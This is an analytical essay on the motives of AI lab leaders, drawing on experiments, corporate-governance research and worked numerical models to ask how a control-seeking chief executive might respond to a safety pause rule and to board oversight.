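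The way the researchers presented the choice may matter, because it is harder to choose the worse bet when your own probability estimates are on the screen. In the working paper, another group saw the actual quiz questions and never estimated any probabilities, and they also bet on themselves 64.9% of the time.

On average, participants gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets for control. The working paper reports that, by a strict count, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule never clearly paid for control, 18 did, and 6 paid to avoid it. The 18 who paid for control gave up about $3 each time, more than a third of the average earnings from a bet.

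That spread is probably more informative about AI labs than the average is. Students come to a laboratory for an hour's pay, whereas a chief executive has sought out a job with a great deal of authority and often fought to keep it. People who enjoy control are presumably more likely to do this, so lab leaders probably value control more than these students do, though any particular leader may not. The students' percentages also shouldn't be applied to a trillion-dollar company. They are shares of the few dollars or points at stake in one choice, whereas the similar 14% average from sales of controlling stakes is a share of a company's equity.

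### What people like about control

An experiment that finds a taste for control may not show what people enjoy about having it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* argues that people want authorship of an outcome, and that this can explain why they keep control in many experiments. It cites evidence that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have a small effect on the prediction. It also cites Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people dislike others interfering with what they earn.

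In *Preferences for power*, a substantial share of participants accepted lower pay to decide what someone else would receive. This kind of power is closer to a lab leader's position than control over only one's own outcomes, because a leader's choices affect employees, customers and the public.

Leaders with these different tastes would react differently to the same rule. A leader who wants authorship might accept an outside safety test if he had helped design it. One who dislikes interference would object no matter how much say he had in the design. One who enjoys power over others might not mind the test if he could impose it on the rest of the industry.

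### Founders who stay in charge

Founders make a similar choice with much more money at stake. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, argued that founders usually must choose between getting rich and staying in charge, because the investors and executives who make a company valuable want some of the control. He tested part of this argument on 6,130 American start-ups in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017). Valuations were 17.1% to 22.0% lower when founders still held the chief executive's job, and likewise when they still controlled the board.

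A founder who keeps control of a less valuable company has not necessarily given up money, because the founder may own a larger share of it. Suppose a start-up would be worth $100 million without founder control and $67 million if the founder kept both the CEO job and control of the board. A founder who would own 30% in the first case and 50% in the second is better off staying in charge, with $33.5 million instead of $30 million. Founder control may also be a result of lower company value rather than its cause, since the most promising companies attract large investments, and large investors ask for board seats.

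In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002), Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen used surveys of American households to study private business owners. On average, owners had more than 70% of their private business wealth in a single company they helped to run, yet private companies as a whole had returned no more than the stock market. An owner could have earned about the same with far less risk by buying shares in many listed companies, so these owners may have accepted the extra risk in order to be their own boss.

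But the owners may have been too optimistic about their companies, or liked a small chance of becoming very rich. The result also depends on the period. Katya Kartashova extended the data in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (2014) and found that private businesses did considerably better than the stock market in the years after the 1990s boom. This evidence that people want control for its own sake is much weaker than the experimental evidence, because nobody asked the owners what they expected to earn and then compared it with what they chose.

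It is even harder to tell whether founders of AI labs want control for its own sake, because investors have not always made them choose between control and money. Anthropic's founders kept their deciding vote and still found plenty of buyers for the shares. If investors barely discounted the shares, keeping the votes cost the founders little, and even someone who only mildly wanted control would have kept them.

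### What AI lab leaders say

With no price to go on, the remaining evidence is mostly what leaders have said. Altman has been unusually direct. Dina reports that Vanity Fair interviewed him on 11 September 2026 and published the interview on 5 October. He said he had once been very motivated by money, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. He said power "would be closer to true", and explained that he had the most interesting and most impactful job in the world and wanted to leave a mark.

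Altman also said that taking no equity had been a mistake. He explained that most people do not think about the world that way, and that having no shares had become a "big trust-destroying thing". He is already rich from other investments, so he may well be right that people look for a hidden motive when a chief executive turns down equity.

Elsewhere Altman has described his power as limited. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he credits his years running Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, with teaching him to govern rather than rule. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he described the personal strain of the job and said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. His view of safety could also lead him to oppose a long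 pause even if he had no concern for his own position. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he refused to be labelled either an accelerationist or a safety advocate, and argued for making AI safer through repeated use in the real world.

Elon Musk has openly asked for influence. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, before shareholders voted on a pay package that could greatly increase his stake, he said he was not comfortable building a "robot army" without at least a strong influence over it. He said his concern was that shareholders might remove him after he had built the robots, not the money, which he was not going to spend. He wanted enough votes for a strong influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

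Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has described his own power as a problem. When an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and gave this as a reason for supporting regulation. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists AI companies among those who might use advanced AI to seize power.

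Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and done more scientific work first. He was describing a limit on his influence, since he works for a parent company and could not set the pace alone once rivals had released chatbots. His remark fits a leader who would gladly slow down if others did, but it does not show whether he would accept someone else deciding when to stop.

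### The 2017 emails

Leaders prepare for interviews, so private messages may be more candid. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk, then their main funder, wanted to run it. In September Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about their doubts. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most things people can. Musk had said he did not want such control, but they wrote that the negotiations had shown "absolute control is extremely important to you". They recalled him saying that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated being one.

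They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship built on AI. All of them had worried that Hassabis might create one. They thought it unwise to give anyone the option of becoming a dictator, so their objection to Musk did not depend on his intentions.

Musk gave a more moderate account in his own emails. He had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to twelve or more members. He was also being asked to supply much of the money. After the email from Brockman and Sutskever, he told them either to start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

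These messages are good evidence of what each person asked for and refused, but weaker evidence of why. Brockman and Sutskever were bargaining over the same control they accused Musk of wanting, and would have worked under him if he had got it. Musk may have wanted control because he enjoyed being in charge, or because he believed anyone else would waste his money. The lawyers in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI also chose which documents to put before the court, and they were trying to win. Those documents include evidence that a founder who worried about control could care about money too. In a private journal from the same period, Brockman wondered what would take him to $1 billion.

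Interviews have the opposite weakness. Altman's answer is fairly credible because it is not especially flattering, and he could have talked only about helping humanity. But "closer to true" compares power with money, so it does not show how much he would give up to keep power. Outside reporting is useful because people who know a leader can describe how he behaved over many years. According to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke with more than a hundred people closely connected to Altman, and with Altman himself. The people around him still have to infer his motives, and some may have competed with him or lost their jobs.

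We would learn more from asking leaders the question Bartling and colleagues put to their principals: how good would someone else's decisions have to be before you let them decide? A chief executive could say in advance how accurate an outside evaluator must be at spotting dangerous models before its verdict binds the lab. A high requirement might reflect honest doubt about evaluators. But if the evaluator met it and the chief executive then raised it without new evidence, doubt would be a much less convincing explanation.

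## Empire-building: what leaders do when size is the reward

Empire-building means expanding an organisation beyond what serves its owners or purpose because its leader gains from size. At an AI lab, size largely means computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that train models and run them for customers. More computing power can produce a better model and a higher rank among rivals, so a leader who wants influence has good reason to buy it. Shareholders also want the lab to buy more, but only as long as doing so is profitable.

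### The owners' scale and the leader's

Suppose a lab is choosing how much to spend on data centres. The first few earn far more than they cost, but each new one earns less than the one before. The chief executive owns 5% of the shares. He also values the influence that comes with each dollar of data centre at 2.5 cents, whether or not the data centre pays. These invented figures are in billions of dollars:

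| Spending | Earnings | Owners' gain | Chief executive's 5% of the gain | Value he puts on the influence | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 48 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 80 | −20 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The owners would stop spending at $16 billion, where the last dollar earns a dollar, but the chief executive would continue to $64 billion, where the owners gain nothing overall. The larger scale costs him $0.8 billion as a shareholder but gives him extra influence that he values at $1.2 billion.

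If α is the leader's fraction of the shares and b is the value he puts on each dollar of size, he stops expanding when the last dollar earns

1 − b ÷ α dollars.

In the example that is 50 cents. If he owned half the shares, it would be 95 cents, and he would stop at about $17.7 billion. A leader with no shares, such as the head of a nonprofit, will keep spending until the money runs out or somebody stops him. Empire-building is therefore easiest when cash is plentiful and oversight is weak.

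### Why managers expand

Economists who spend time with business executives notice how much the executives talk about growth. Baumol (1972), in *On the Theory of Expansion of the Firm*, thought that standing still at the most profitable size would be "abhorrent to the captains of industry". In his 1959 model, managers maximise sales as long as profits stay high enough to keep shareholders content. If the owners in the example insisted on a gain of at least $12 billion, a manager like this would spend $36 billion, the most that would still satisfy them.

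In his 1964 dissertation, Oliver Williamson assumed that managers often had effective control of their companies and cared about other things besides profit. Williamson (1972) used a model of the firm in which managers like certain kinds of spending, a taste he called "expense preference". A manager with this preference might hire more staff than the work requires.

Williamson later gave the idea less weight, as he explained in *Microanalytic Business History*. The historian Alfred Chandler had shown him that large American companies had split into divisions, with a head office that watched each division's results and moved cash to the most profitable ones. A division head who wanted an empire then had to compete for the money. This arrangement works well against empire-building by middle managers, but it does less to restrain a chief executive, who runs the head office.

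Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explained that shareholders should worry most when a company has free cash flow, the cash left over once it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like that cash back, but a manager who pays it out controls fewer resources and must ask investors for money the next time he wants to build something. Jensen's remedy was debt, because a company can promise higher dividends and cut them later, whereas lenders who don't get their interest can take the company to bankruptcy court.

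His main example was the oil industry. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then demand fell, leaving the industry rich but too large. The ten biggest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept spending heavily on exploration even though it earned less than the cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon an office equipment maker.

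Jensen cited a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella of how investors reacted to companies' spending announcements. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and to rise when it announced less. Industrial companies' share prices tended to move in the opposite direction when they announced changes in spending. This contrast makes the evidence persuasive, because it means investors were not simply hostile to spending. But it does not establish why oil managers spent so much. A manager who expected oil prices to keep rising would have drilled too many wells even without wanting a bigger company.

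### Growth that makes a leader hard to replace

A leader may also expand to protect his job. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes a railway with a lot of spare cash, run by the best railway manager available. Shareholders might do better if he paid the cash out as dividends. But if he upgrades the railway instead, the company has more assets that he runs better than anyone else could, so losing him would cost it more.

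Suppose that, in the earlier example, a successor would earn the lab 10% less from the same data centres. Replacing the chief executive would then cost the company $3.2 billion in earnings if it had $16 billion of data centres, and $6.4 billion if it had $64 billion of them. By the time it has the larger amount, the board may realise that the expansion was a mistake, but the money has been spent and the chief executive is twice as expensive to lose. He can use that to ask for higher pay or more freedom over strategy.

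An investment entrenches a leader, or makes them hard to remove, only if a successor cannot easily undo it. Shleifer and Vishny thought hiring ordinary workers was a poor way to do this, since the next manager could fire them, and that a specialised plant was better. Computing power is probably somewhere in between. A successor could rent spare chips to another lab, though perhaps at a loss, but would find it harder to get out of long contracts for electricity and buildings.

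Personal loyalty may entrench an AI lab's leader more than data centres do. A manager can make promises to valuable employees that rest on his own reputation, so some would leave if he did. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left.

They used the same idea to explain why a company's share price can jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even if firing him would have hurt shareholders. A fired executive can take his relationships with him, but if he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay him.

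One remedy is a fixed investment budget, which companies often impose on their divisions. It slows spending enough for the board to see how a manager performs before providing more money, but it also blocks some good projects. An AI lab that expects to fall behind its competitors if it waits a year would see the delay as a serious drawback.

### What happens when votes exceed profits

If leaders build empires at shareholders' expense, the problem should be worse where they have many votes and a small share of the profits. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) tested this on US companies between 1995 and 2003. In its largest sample, of 503 companies, directors and officers held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash-flow rights. For each company, the paper divided their percentage of the votes by their percentage of the cash-flow rights. The table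 shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio, after controlling for factors such as company size and industry.

| Outcome | Observations | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of cash | 2,440 company-years | 8 cents lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 1,164 company-years | 27 cents lower |
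| Chief executive's yearly pay | 791 company-years | $1.05 million higher |
| Abnormal share return around an acquisition announcement | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Chance that this return was negative | 410 acquisitions | 6.3 percentage points higher |

The result for cash fits Jensen's argument well. Investors seem to value a dollar in the company's account less when they expect insiders to waste some of it. But this result is statistically the weakest of the group. The result for capital spending is stronger and more relevant to data centres, though it covers only years when a company raised that spending by at least 5%.

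Masulis and colleagues also looked at what companies did after investors reacted badly to a proposed acquisition. Among the quarter of deals with the worst reactions, they estimated a 9.3% chance of withdrawal for companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% for those with the highest. Only 24 companies in the whole sample withdrew their bids, so these estimates are imprecise. Still, going ahead after investors object is better evidence of empire-building than making a bad bid, which could be a mistake.

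These are correlations, and insiders choose how many votes to keep. Poor managers might hold on to votes because they fear dismissal, and their acquisitions might be poor because they lack skill, not because they hold extra votes. The results held when Masulis and colleagues controlled for past performance, but they accepted that they could not rule out every explanation of this kind. On average, capital spending at these companies added to shareholder value, and share prices rose slightly when the companies announced acquisitions, so the results don't show that their growth was usually wasteful.

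Oversight can also weaken because shareholders have less information. Hope and Thomas (2008), in *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure*, studied a change in US accounting rules after which most multinationals no longer had to report their earnings by region. Companies that stopped reporting them expanded their foreign sales more, earned lower profit margins abroad and had a lower market value than those that continued.

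One would expect this pattern if managers expanded where shareholders could no longer see the results. But the companies chose whether to stop reporting, and a company already planning a costly expansion into a foreign market might have wanted to hide its margins from competitors as well as its owners.

### The quiet life

The best-designed study of what managers do when they are safe from removal, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003), found little empire-building. It examined what happened after 30 US states passed laws between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers usually lose their jobs after a hostile takeover, so these laws made them more secure.

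Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, but both factories were in the same local economy. The data included more than 224,000 yearly observations of individual American factories from 1976 to 1995.

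The protected companies did not change significantly in size or capital spending, though they should have grown if their managers wanted empires. The yearly chance that a company would open or buy a new plant fell by about two percentage points, from a norm of about 6.5%, and the chance that it would close or sell an old one fell by about the same amount, from about 9%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity and the return on capital fell.

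Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather avoid trouble than build an empire. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one means learning a new business. The one exception they found was staff numbers in head offices and similar sites, which rose by roughly 8% to 11%. That increase looks a lot like Williamson's expense preference.

*Incentives vs. Control*, by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, found similar evidence in dual-class companies. Sales growth, capital spending, and research and advertising were lower where insiders had more votes, and higher where they had a larger claim on profits. Gompers and colleagues suggested that secure insiders invest too little. Masulis and colleagues used the same list of companies but examined how much each extra dollar of investment was worth. The findings need not conflict, because secure insiders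 may invest less overall and still choose worse projects.

Strong competition also seems to keep managers from taking it easy, even when no one is trying to take over the company. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, studied the same 30 laws with a broader set of companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Corporate Governance Matter?* puts the number in their 2007 draft at 10,960. Giroud and Mueller found that operating performance fell, and wages and overhead costs rose, only in industries with little competition. They also found that when newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell significantly in those industries but hardly moved in competitive ones.

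### Which kind of leader runs an AI lab?

Lab leaders look much more like empire-builders than like the average manager in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Many of them founded their companies, and they chose a demanding industry. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that studies of acquisitions find more empire-building than theirs did, perhaps because managers who make acquisitions are more likely than others to enjoy expanding their companies. People who start frontier AI labs are probably also more likely to enjoy it.

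Giroud and Mueller's result supports the same conclusion, though it does not apply neatly to frontier AI. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, which is 0.01 for a hundred equal companies and 0.25 for four. Frontier AI would look rather uncompetitive by that measure, because so few companies build the most capable models. Yet those companies compete hard with one another, and a leader who cares about rank would suffer almost at once for slacking.

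But a leader can be eager for growth and still avoid unpleasant decisions. The protected managers opened fewer new plants, and they also closed fewer old ones. At an AI lab, the equivalent of closing a plant might be withdrawing a popular model or ending a project that a senior researcher has spent two years on. A board should not assume that an ambitious chief executive will find those decisions easy.

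### Testing AI companies' spending

AI companies spend enough on computing power to raise the question of whether their leaders are empire-building. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The leaders' own finances do not rule out empire-building either. Altman owns almost no shares in OpenAI, so he has little money to lose if their value falls. The Anthropic founders' share of the vote is about five times their share of the equity, compared with an average of 2.2 times in Masulis and colleagues' largest sample. Giving away the equity they have pledged would make the founders look worse on this measure, because it would raise the ratio to about 25.

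Jensen's argument, however, gives some reason to think that labs are less prone to waste than the oil companies were. He expected less waste in fast-growing organisations that have profitable projects but no spare cash, because they must keep returning to investors, who can examine their plans each time. An independent lab that has to raise money for its next data centre fits that description. Google DeepMind differs because its parent, Alphabet, can fund AI from advertising profits without asking investors first, at least until the spending exceeds those profits.

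Investors can only partly restrain a lab's expansion. After a share sale as large as Anthropic's, a lab may have enough cash to build for some time before it has to ask investors for more. Some investors also sell chips or computing power to the labs they fund, and they may approve a data centre because the lab will spend the money with them. Even careful investors look for wasted money rather than risks to everyone else.

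Heavy spending also has ordinary explanations. More computing power has generally produced better models, so a lab may expect a data centre to pay for itself. Competition can also push spending up, even if no leader enjoys running a bigger lab. If two labs split a $100 billion market equally and each spends $10 billion, each gains $40 billion. If only one raises its spending to $40 billion, it takes $90 billion of the market and gains $50 billion, while the other gains nothing. So both spend $40 billion, and each gains only $10 billion. Each lab's shareholders would have wanted it to spend the extra money, although both groups would have been better off if both labs had kept spending at $10 billion.

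A leader with a public mission may spend as much as an empire-builder to keep his lab at the front, so high spending is poor evidence of empire-building. Shleifer and Vishny complained that it is almost impossible to reject the theory that managers simply please themselves, because it amounts to saying that "managers like to do whatever we observe them doing". The claim that a leader is empire-building is useful only if it predicts something that the other explanations do not.

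A fall in the expected earnings from new data centres would help show whether a leader was building for profit or for size. A leader who wanted profit would cancel some of them, while one who wanted size would look for a new reason to go ahead, much as the oil companies found other businesses to buy. The lab's internal records could also help by showing what return the chief executive forecast for the latest data centre, whether other projects had to meet the same standard, and what happened when an earlier forecast proved wrong. The return on the latest project matters more than the average return, because in the worked example the lab as a whole still breaks even at four times the right size.

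Share prices could help detect empire-building at listed companies. If a lab's share price fell whenever it announced more spending, and fell further at labs whose leaders had many votes and few shares, the pattern would resemble the evidence from oil and dual-class companies. Price reactions would be hard to interpret on their own, because investors may also take an order for more chips as a sign that sales are strong. There are also too few frontier labs for the statistical methods Masulis and colleagues used.

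It would be easier to test whether competition explains a leader's spending if rivals agreed to limit their spending and could verify compliance. A leader who had been spending only to keep up should welcome the agreement, while one who wanted size for its own sake would try to get out of it. A leader who cared only about rank might also accept it, provided it preserved his lab's lead.

A sincere mission is the hardest motive to distinguish from empire-building, since both can persist despite bad financial news. The two motives should lead to different choices about computing power that would serve the mission without adding to the leader's influence. A mission-driven leader should be willing to give a meaningful amount of it to outside safety researchers whose findings he cannot control, or to let another lab use it if that lab would do the work better. One refusal proves little, but a leader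 who refused every such request while telling investors that the mission required more data centres would be hard to believe.

Data centres make a pause more expensive. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, $16 billion worth lose about $1 billion during a three-month pause, and $64 billion worth lose about $4 billion. The lab can reduce this cost by using the chips for other work. But even a leader who expanded for entirely public-spirited reasons may still have lenders to pay and a stronger reason than before to keep releasing models.

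## A model of an influence-seeking leader facing a safety rule

A leader whose lab has to pause stands to lose money and rank, and if she ignores the rule she may lose her job. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much each loss matters to her decision.

### Obey or proceed

Suppose a safety rule requires a lab to stop work on its best model for three months. The leader can obey or proceed. Proceeding gains her

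sΔV + BΔp.

Here s is the fraction of the company she owns, and ΔV is how much a pause would reduce the company's value. B is the value she puts on control, measured as the smallest sum she would accept to give it up. Δp is how much a pause would reduce her chance of keeping a leading position.

Several things may count against proceeding. The board might pay a bonus for obeying, or a regulator might fine her for a violation. She may care about the harm to the public. The board may also find out and remove her, in which case she loses B. If d is the chance of detection and r is the chance that the board removes a leader it has caught, she proceeds only if

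sΔV + BΔp > bonus + d × fine + concern for public harm + d × r × B.

Suppose she owns 1% of the company, a pause would cost it $50 billion, she values control at $20 billion, and pausing would lower her chance of staying in front by 0.1, or ten percentage points. Proceeding then gains her

0.01 × $50 billion + $20 billion × 0.1 = $0.5 billion + $2 billion = $2.5 billion.

Her shares explain only a fifth of this. If she gave them all away, she would still gain $2 billion by proceeding.

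The first two numbers are realistic for a large lab. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimated that each co-founder owns about 1.4% of the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion the day after its shares began trading. A $50 billion loss would be between 4% and 5% of that. The $20 billion value of control is much less certain. It is 2% of the equity in a $1 trillion company, between the US average of 1% and the international average of 14% from sales of controlling stakes. A particular leader's figure could be far outside that range.

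Now suppose there is no bonus or fine and she does not care about the public, but she has a 50% chance of being found out and, if so, a 40% chance of losing her job. Violating the rule has an expected cost of

0.5 × 0.4 × $20 billion = $4 billion.

This expected cost is more than the $2.5 billion she would gain, so she obeys. The result depends heavily on how likely she is to be caught. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. At that rate the expected cost would be about $2.7 billion, barely enough to deter her.

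### Changing the value of control and the risk of losing the lead

One might expect a leader who values control more to be harder to restrain. But she also has more to lose if the board removes her. Dividing everything by B shows that, with no bonus, fine or concern for the public, she obeys if

d × r > Δp + sΔV ÷ B.

In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.125. For a leader who values control very highly, the last term is close to zero. Her choice then depends on whether she is more likely to lose her job by proceeding than to lose the lead by pausing.

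The table keeps the leader's 1% stake, the $50 billion cost of a pause and the same chances of detection and removal. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Value of control (B) | Expected cost of removal | Gain if Δp = 0 | Gain if Δp = 0.1 | Gain if Δp = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5: proceeds | 0.7: proceeds | 1.1: proceeds |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5: obeys | 2.5: obeys | 6.5: proceeds |
| 100 | 20 | 0.5: obeys | 10.5: obeys | 30.5: proceeds |

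The leader in the top row cares little about her job, so the threat of removal hardly affects her. Her shares are the main reason she proceeds when a pause would lower her rank only slightly or not at all, and taking them away would make her obey in the first two columns. In the last column, all three leaders proceed because they are more likely to lose the lead by pausing than to lose their jobs by proceeding. A board could make the leader in the middle row pause there by raising the chance of removal after detection from 40% to more than 65%.

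Δp depends on both the race itself and what the leader believes about it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A leader who believed this would expect a pause in that work to greatly reduce the company's chance of beating its rivals.

The main idea of political economy models by Barro and Ferejohn is that voters should let a politician gain just enough from office that the fear of losing it prevents serious misbehaviour (Acemoglu, 2017, *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*). Similarly, a board that made the chief executive's job less attractive would weaken its threat to dismiss her.

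The threat of dismissal also weakens when a leader is about to leave anyway. Besley's *Paying Politicians* models politicians who can serve at most two terms, so a politician in the second term has no further election to lose. A lab leader close to retirement also has little to fear from dismissal, but she may still care a great deal about whether the lab she built stays ahead.

The model treats losing the lead and losing the job as equally bad, which is too simple. The head of the second-best lab still has a lot of influence. If second place is worth half as much to her as first, the part of the temptation that comes from control falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. But a dismissed leader may be able to raise money for a new lab, in which case she loses less than B when she is removed.

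### Why bonuses and fines are weak

Without the threat of removal, a board would have to pay the leader in the example a bonus of more than $2.5 billion to make her obey the safety rule. That is nearly 140 times the $18 million that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei earned in 2025, most of it in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*).

Ordinary bonuses mean little to people as rich as Anthropic's co-founders, who each have shares worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. $18 million is the same fraction of that wealth as $90 is of $100,000.

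Greater wealth also raises the dollar value a leader places on control. Economists often assume that each 1% increase in wealth adds about the same satisfaction, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose fortune has doubled. If the leader's fortune doubles and she enjoys control as much as before, compensating her for losing it takes twice as many dollars. In the example, B would rise to $40 billion and the gain from proceeding to $4.5 billion, of which her shares would account for only a ninth. A stock market listing that makes founders rich may therefore make it more expensive to compensate them for losing control.

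A leader who plans to give her money away may be an exception. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, although Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. The tenth billion given to a good cause might do almost as much good as the first, so a bonus could still appeal to such a donor, though it would have to be in the billions.

Admati and colleagues point out that a manager bears all of a personal fine, but bears a fine on the company only through her share of the profits. If the lab had to pay $10 billion for breaking the rule, a leader with 1% of the shares would lose $100 million, or an expected $50 million if the chance of detection were 50%. A personal fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter her without the threat of removal.

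Even a personal fine may not work, because the company can insure the manager, reimburse her or give her a larger share of the profits. Admati and colleagues modelled a company that earns money from one activity that benefits society and another that harms it. In their numerical example, the harm was 9.00 without a fine. A fine on the company reduced it to 7.65 if the manager's pay stayed the same. But the company then found it profitable to raise her share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%, which increased the harm to 8.17 and undid nearly two-fifths of the improvement.

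The model assumes that the people who set the manager's pay want as much profit as possible. Directors who took a lab's safety mission seriously might refuse to reimburse a leader who broke the rule, while those who mainly wanted to stay ahead of rivals might gladly do it.

Stricter rules can also backfire if the penalty stays the same. Admati and colleagues showed this for a fixed fine on misconduct above a threshold. The company stayed just below a moderately low threshold to avoid the fine, but when the threshold was very low, staying below it cost too much, so the company paid the fine and went back to as much misconduct as before.

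Lengthening the pause can have the same effect. Suppose a six-month pause reduces firm value and the chance of keeping the lead by twice as much as a three-month pause. The leader then gains $5 billion by proceeding, which is more than the $4 billion expected cost of removal, so she doesn't pause, although she would have followed a three-month rule. With the same chance of detection, she would follow the six-month rule only if the board were more than 50% likely to remove her once it caught her.

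### When shares make a leader more careful

So far the leader's shares have always given her a reason to proceed. They can have the opposite effect if proceeding might cause an accident that destroys the company. If a is the chance of such an accident and V is the value of the company, proceeding gains her

s(ΔV − aV) + B(Δp − a).

The second term has changed too, because she would lose control of the company if an accident destroyed it. With V at $1 trillion and no threat of removal, pausing is better for the value of her shares once the chance of an accident exceeds 5%, but better for her control only once it exceeds 10%.

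Suppose the chance is 9%. Proceeding would cost her $0.4 billion as a shareholder and gain her control worth $0.2 billion to her, so she pauses. If she had no shares, she would proceed, so in this case giving her no equity would make the lab less safe.

But shares change her decision only over a narrow range of risks. A leader with no shares pauses when the risk exceeds 10%, one with 1% of the company when it exceeds about 8.3%, and one with 10% of the company when it exceeds about 5.8%. These are huge risks for a company to take. If the chance of an accident were one in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a risky release, shareholders would still gain $49 billion by proceeding, so her shares would make her less cautious. Shares also wouldn't discourage harm that cost the company nothing, such as a crime that nobody could trace to its model.

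A small stake does little to restrain the leader, even when proceeding is clearly bad for shareholders. In the original example, the leader gains $2 billion in control by proceeding. With 1% of the shares, she would proceed unless it cost shareholders more than $200 billion. That threshold falls to $20 billion if she owns 10% and $4 billion if she owns half the company.

*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) derives this pattern for shareholders who have secure control of a company but own a small part of it. In its example, a controller can choose a worse project that brings them private benefits equal to 3% of its value. A controller with half the shares will choose it only if the better project is less than 3% more valuable. For a controller with a tenth of the shares, that threshold rises to 27%.

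Bebchuk and colleagues thought that reputation and the law could limit the damage, since a controller who has treated investors badly will pay more to raise money again. These constraints are much less likely to help when the shareholders profit and the public bears the risk.

### The incentive to disarm the check

The threat of removal makes the leader obey, but it also gives her a reason to eliminate the threat. Obeying means forgoing the $2.5 billion she would have gained by proceeding, so she would pay up to that amount to remove the check. She might do this by choosing directors who would never vote against her, or by making the inspector depend on her for access.

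Weakening the check would help her only if it cut the chance of removal after detection from 40% to below 25%. At 25%, she would lose as much as she gained by violating the rule. Each percentage-point reduction below that is worth $100 million to her. So the same concession from a board may matter very little or a great deal, depending on how strong the check was before.

She may not have to spend her own money either. If the company pays to win over a hostile investor or director, she bears only 1% of the cost because she owns 1% of the shares.

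The incentive is even stronger after she has broken the rule and the board has found out. She now has a 40% chance of losing something she values at $20 billion, so she would give up to $8 billion to avoid the vote. Suppose she knows in advance that, if caught, she could always avoid removal for $3 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, she expects to pay $1.5 billion, which is less than she gains by proceeding. Making removal certain after detection would not deter her, since she would still pay the $3 billion and keep her job. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would deter her, because she would then expect to pay $2.7 billion, which is more than she gains.

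*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a firm that faces a penalty and can either pay it or spend money on subverting the law, for example by intimidating or bribing judges or delaying the trial. The firm chooses whichever is cheaper, so it may never pay a very large penalty.

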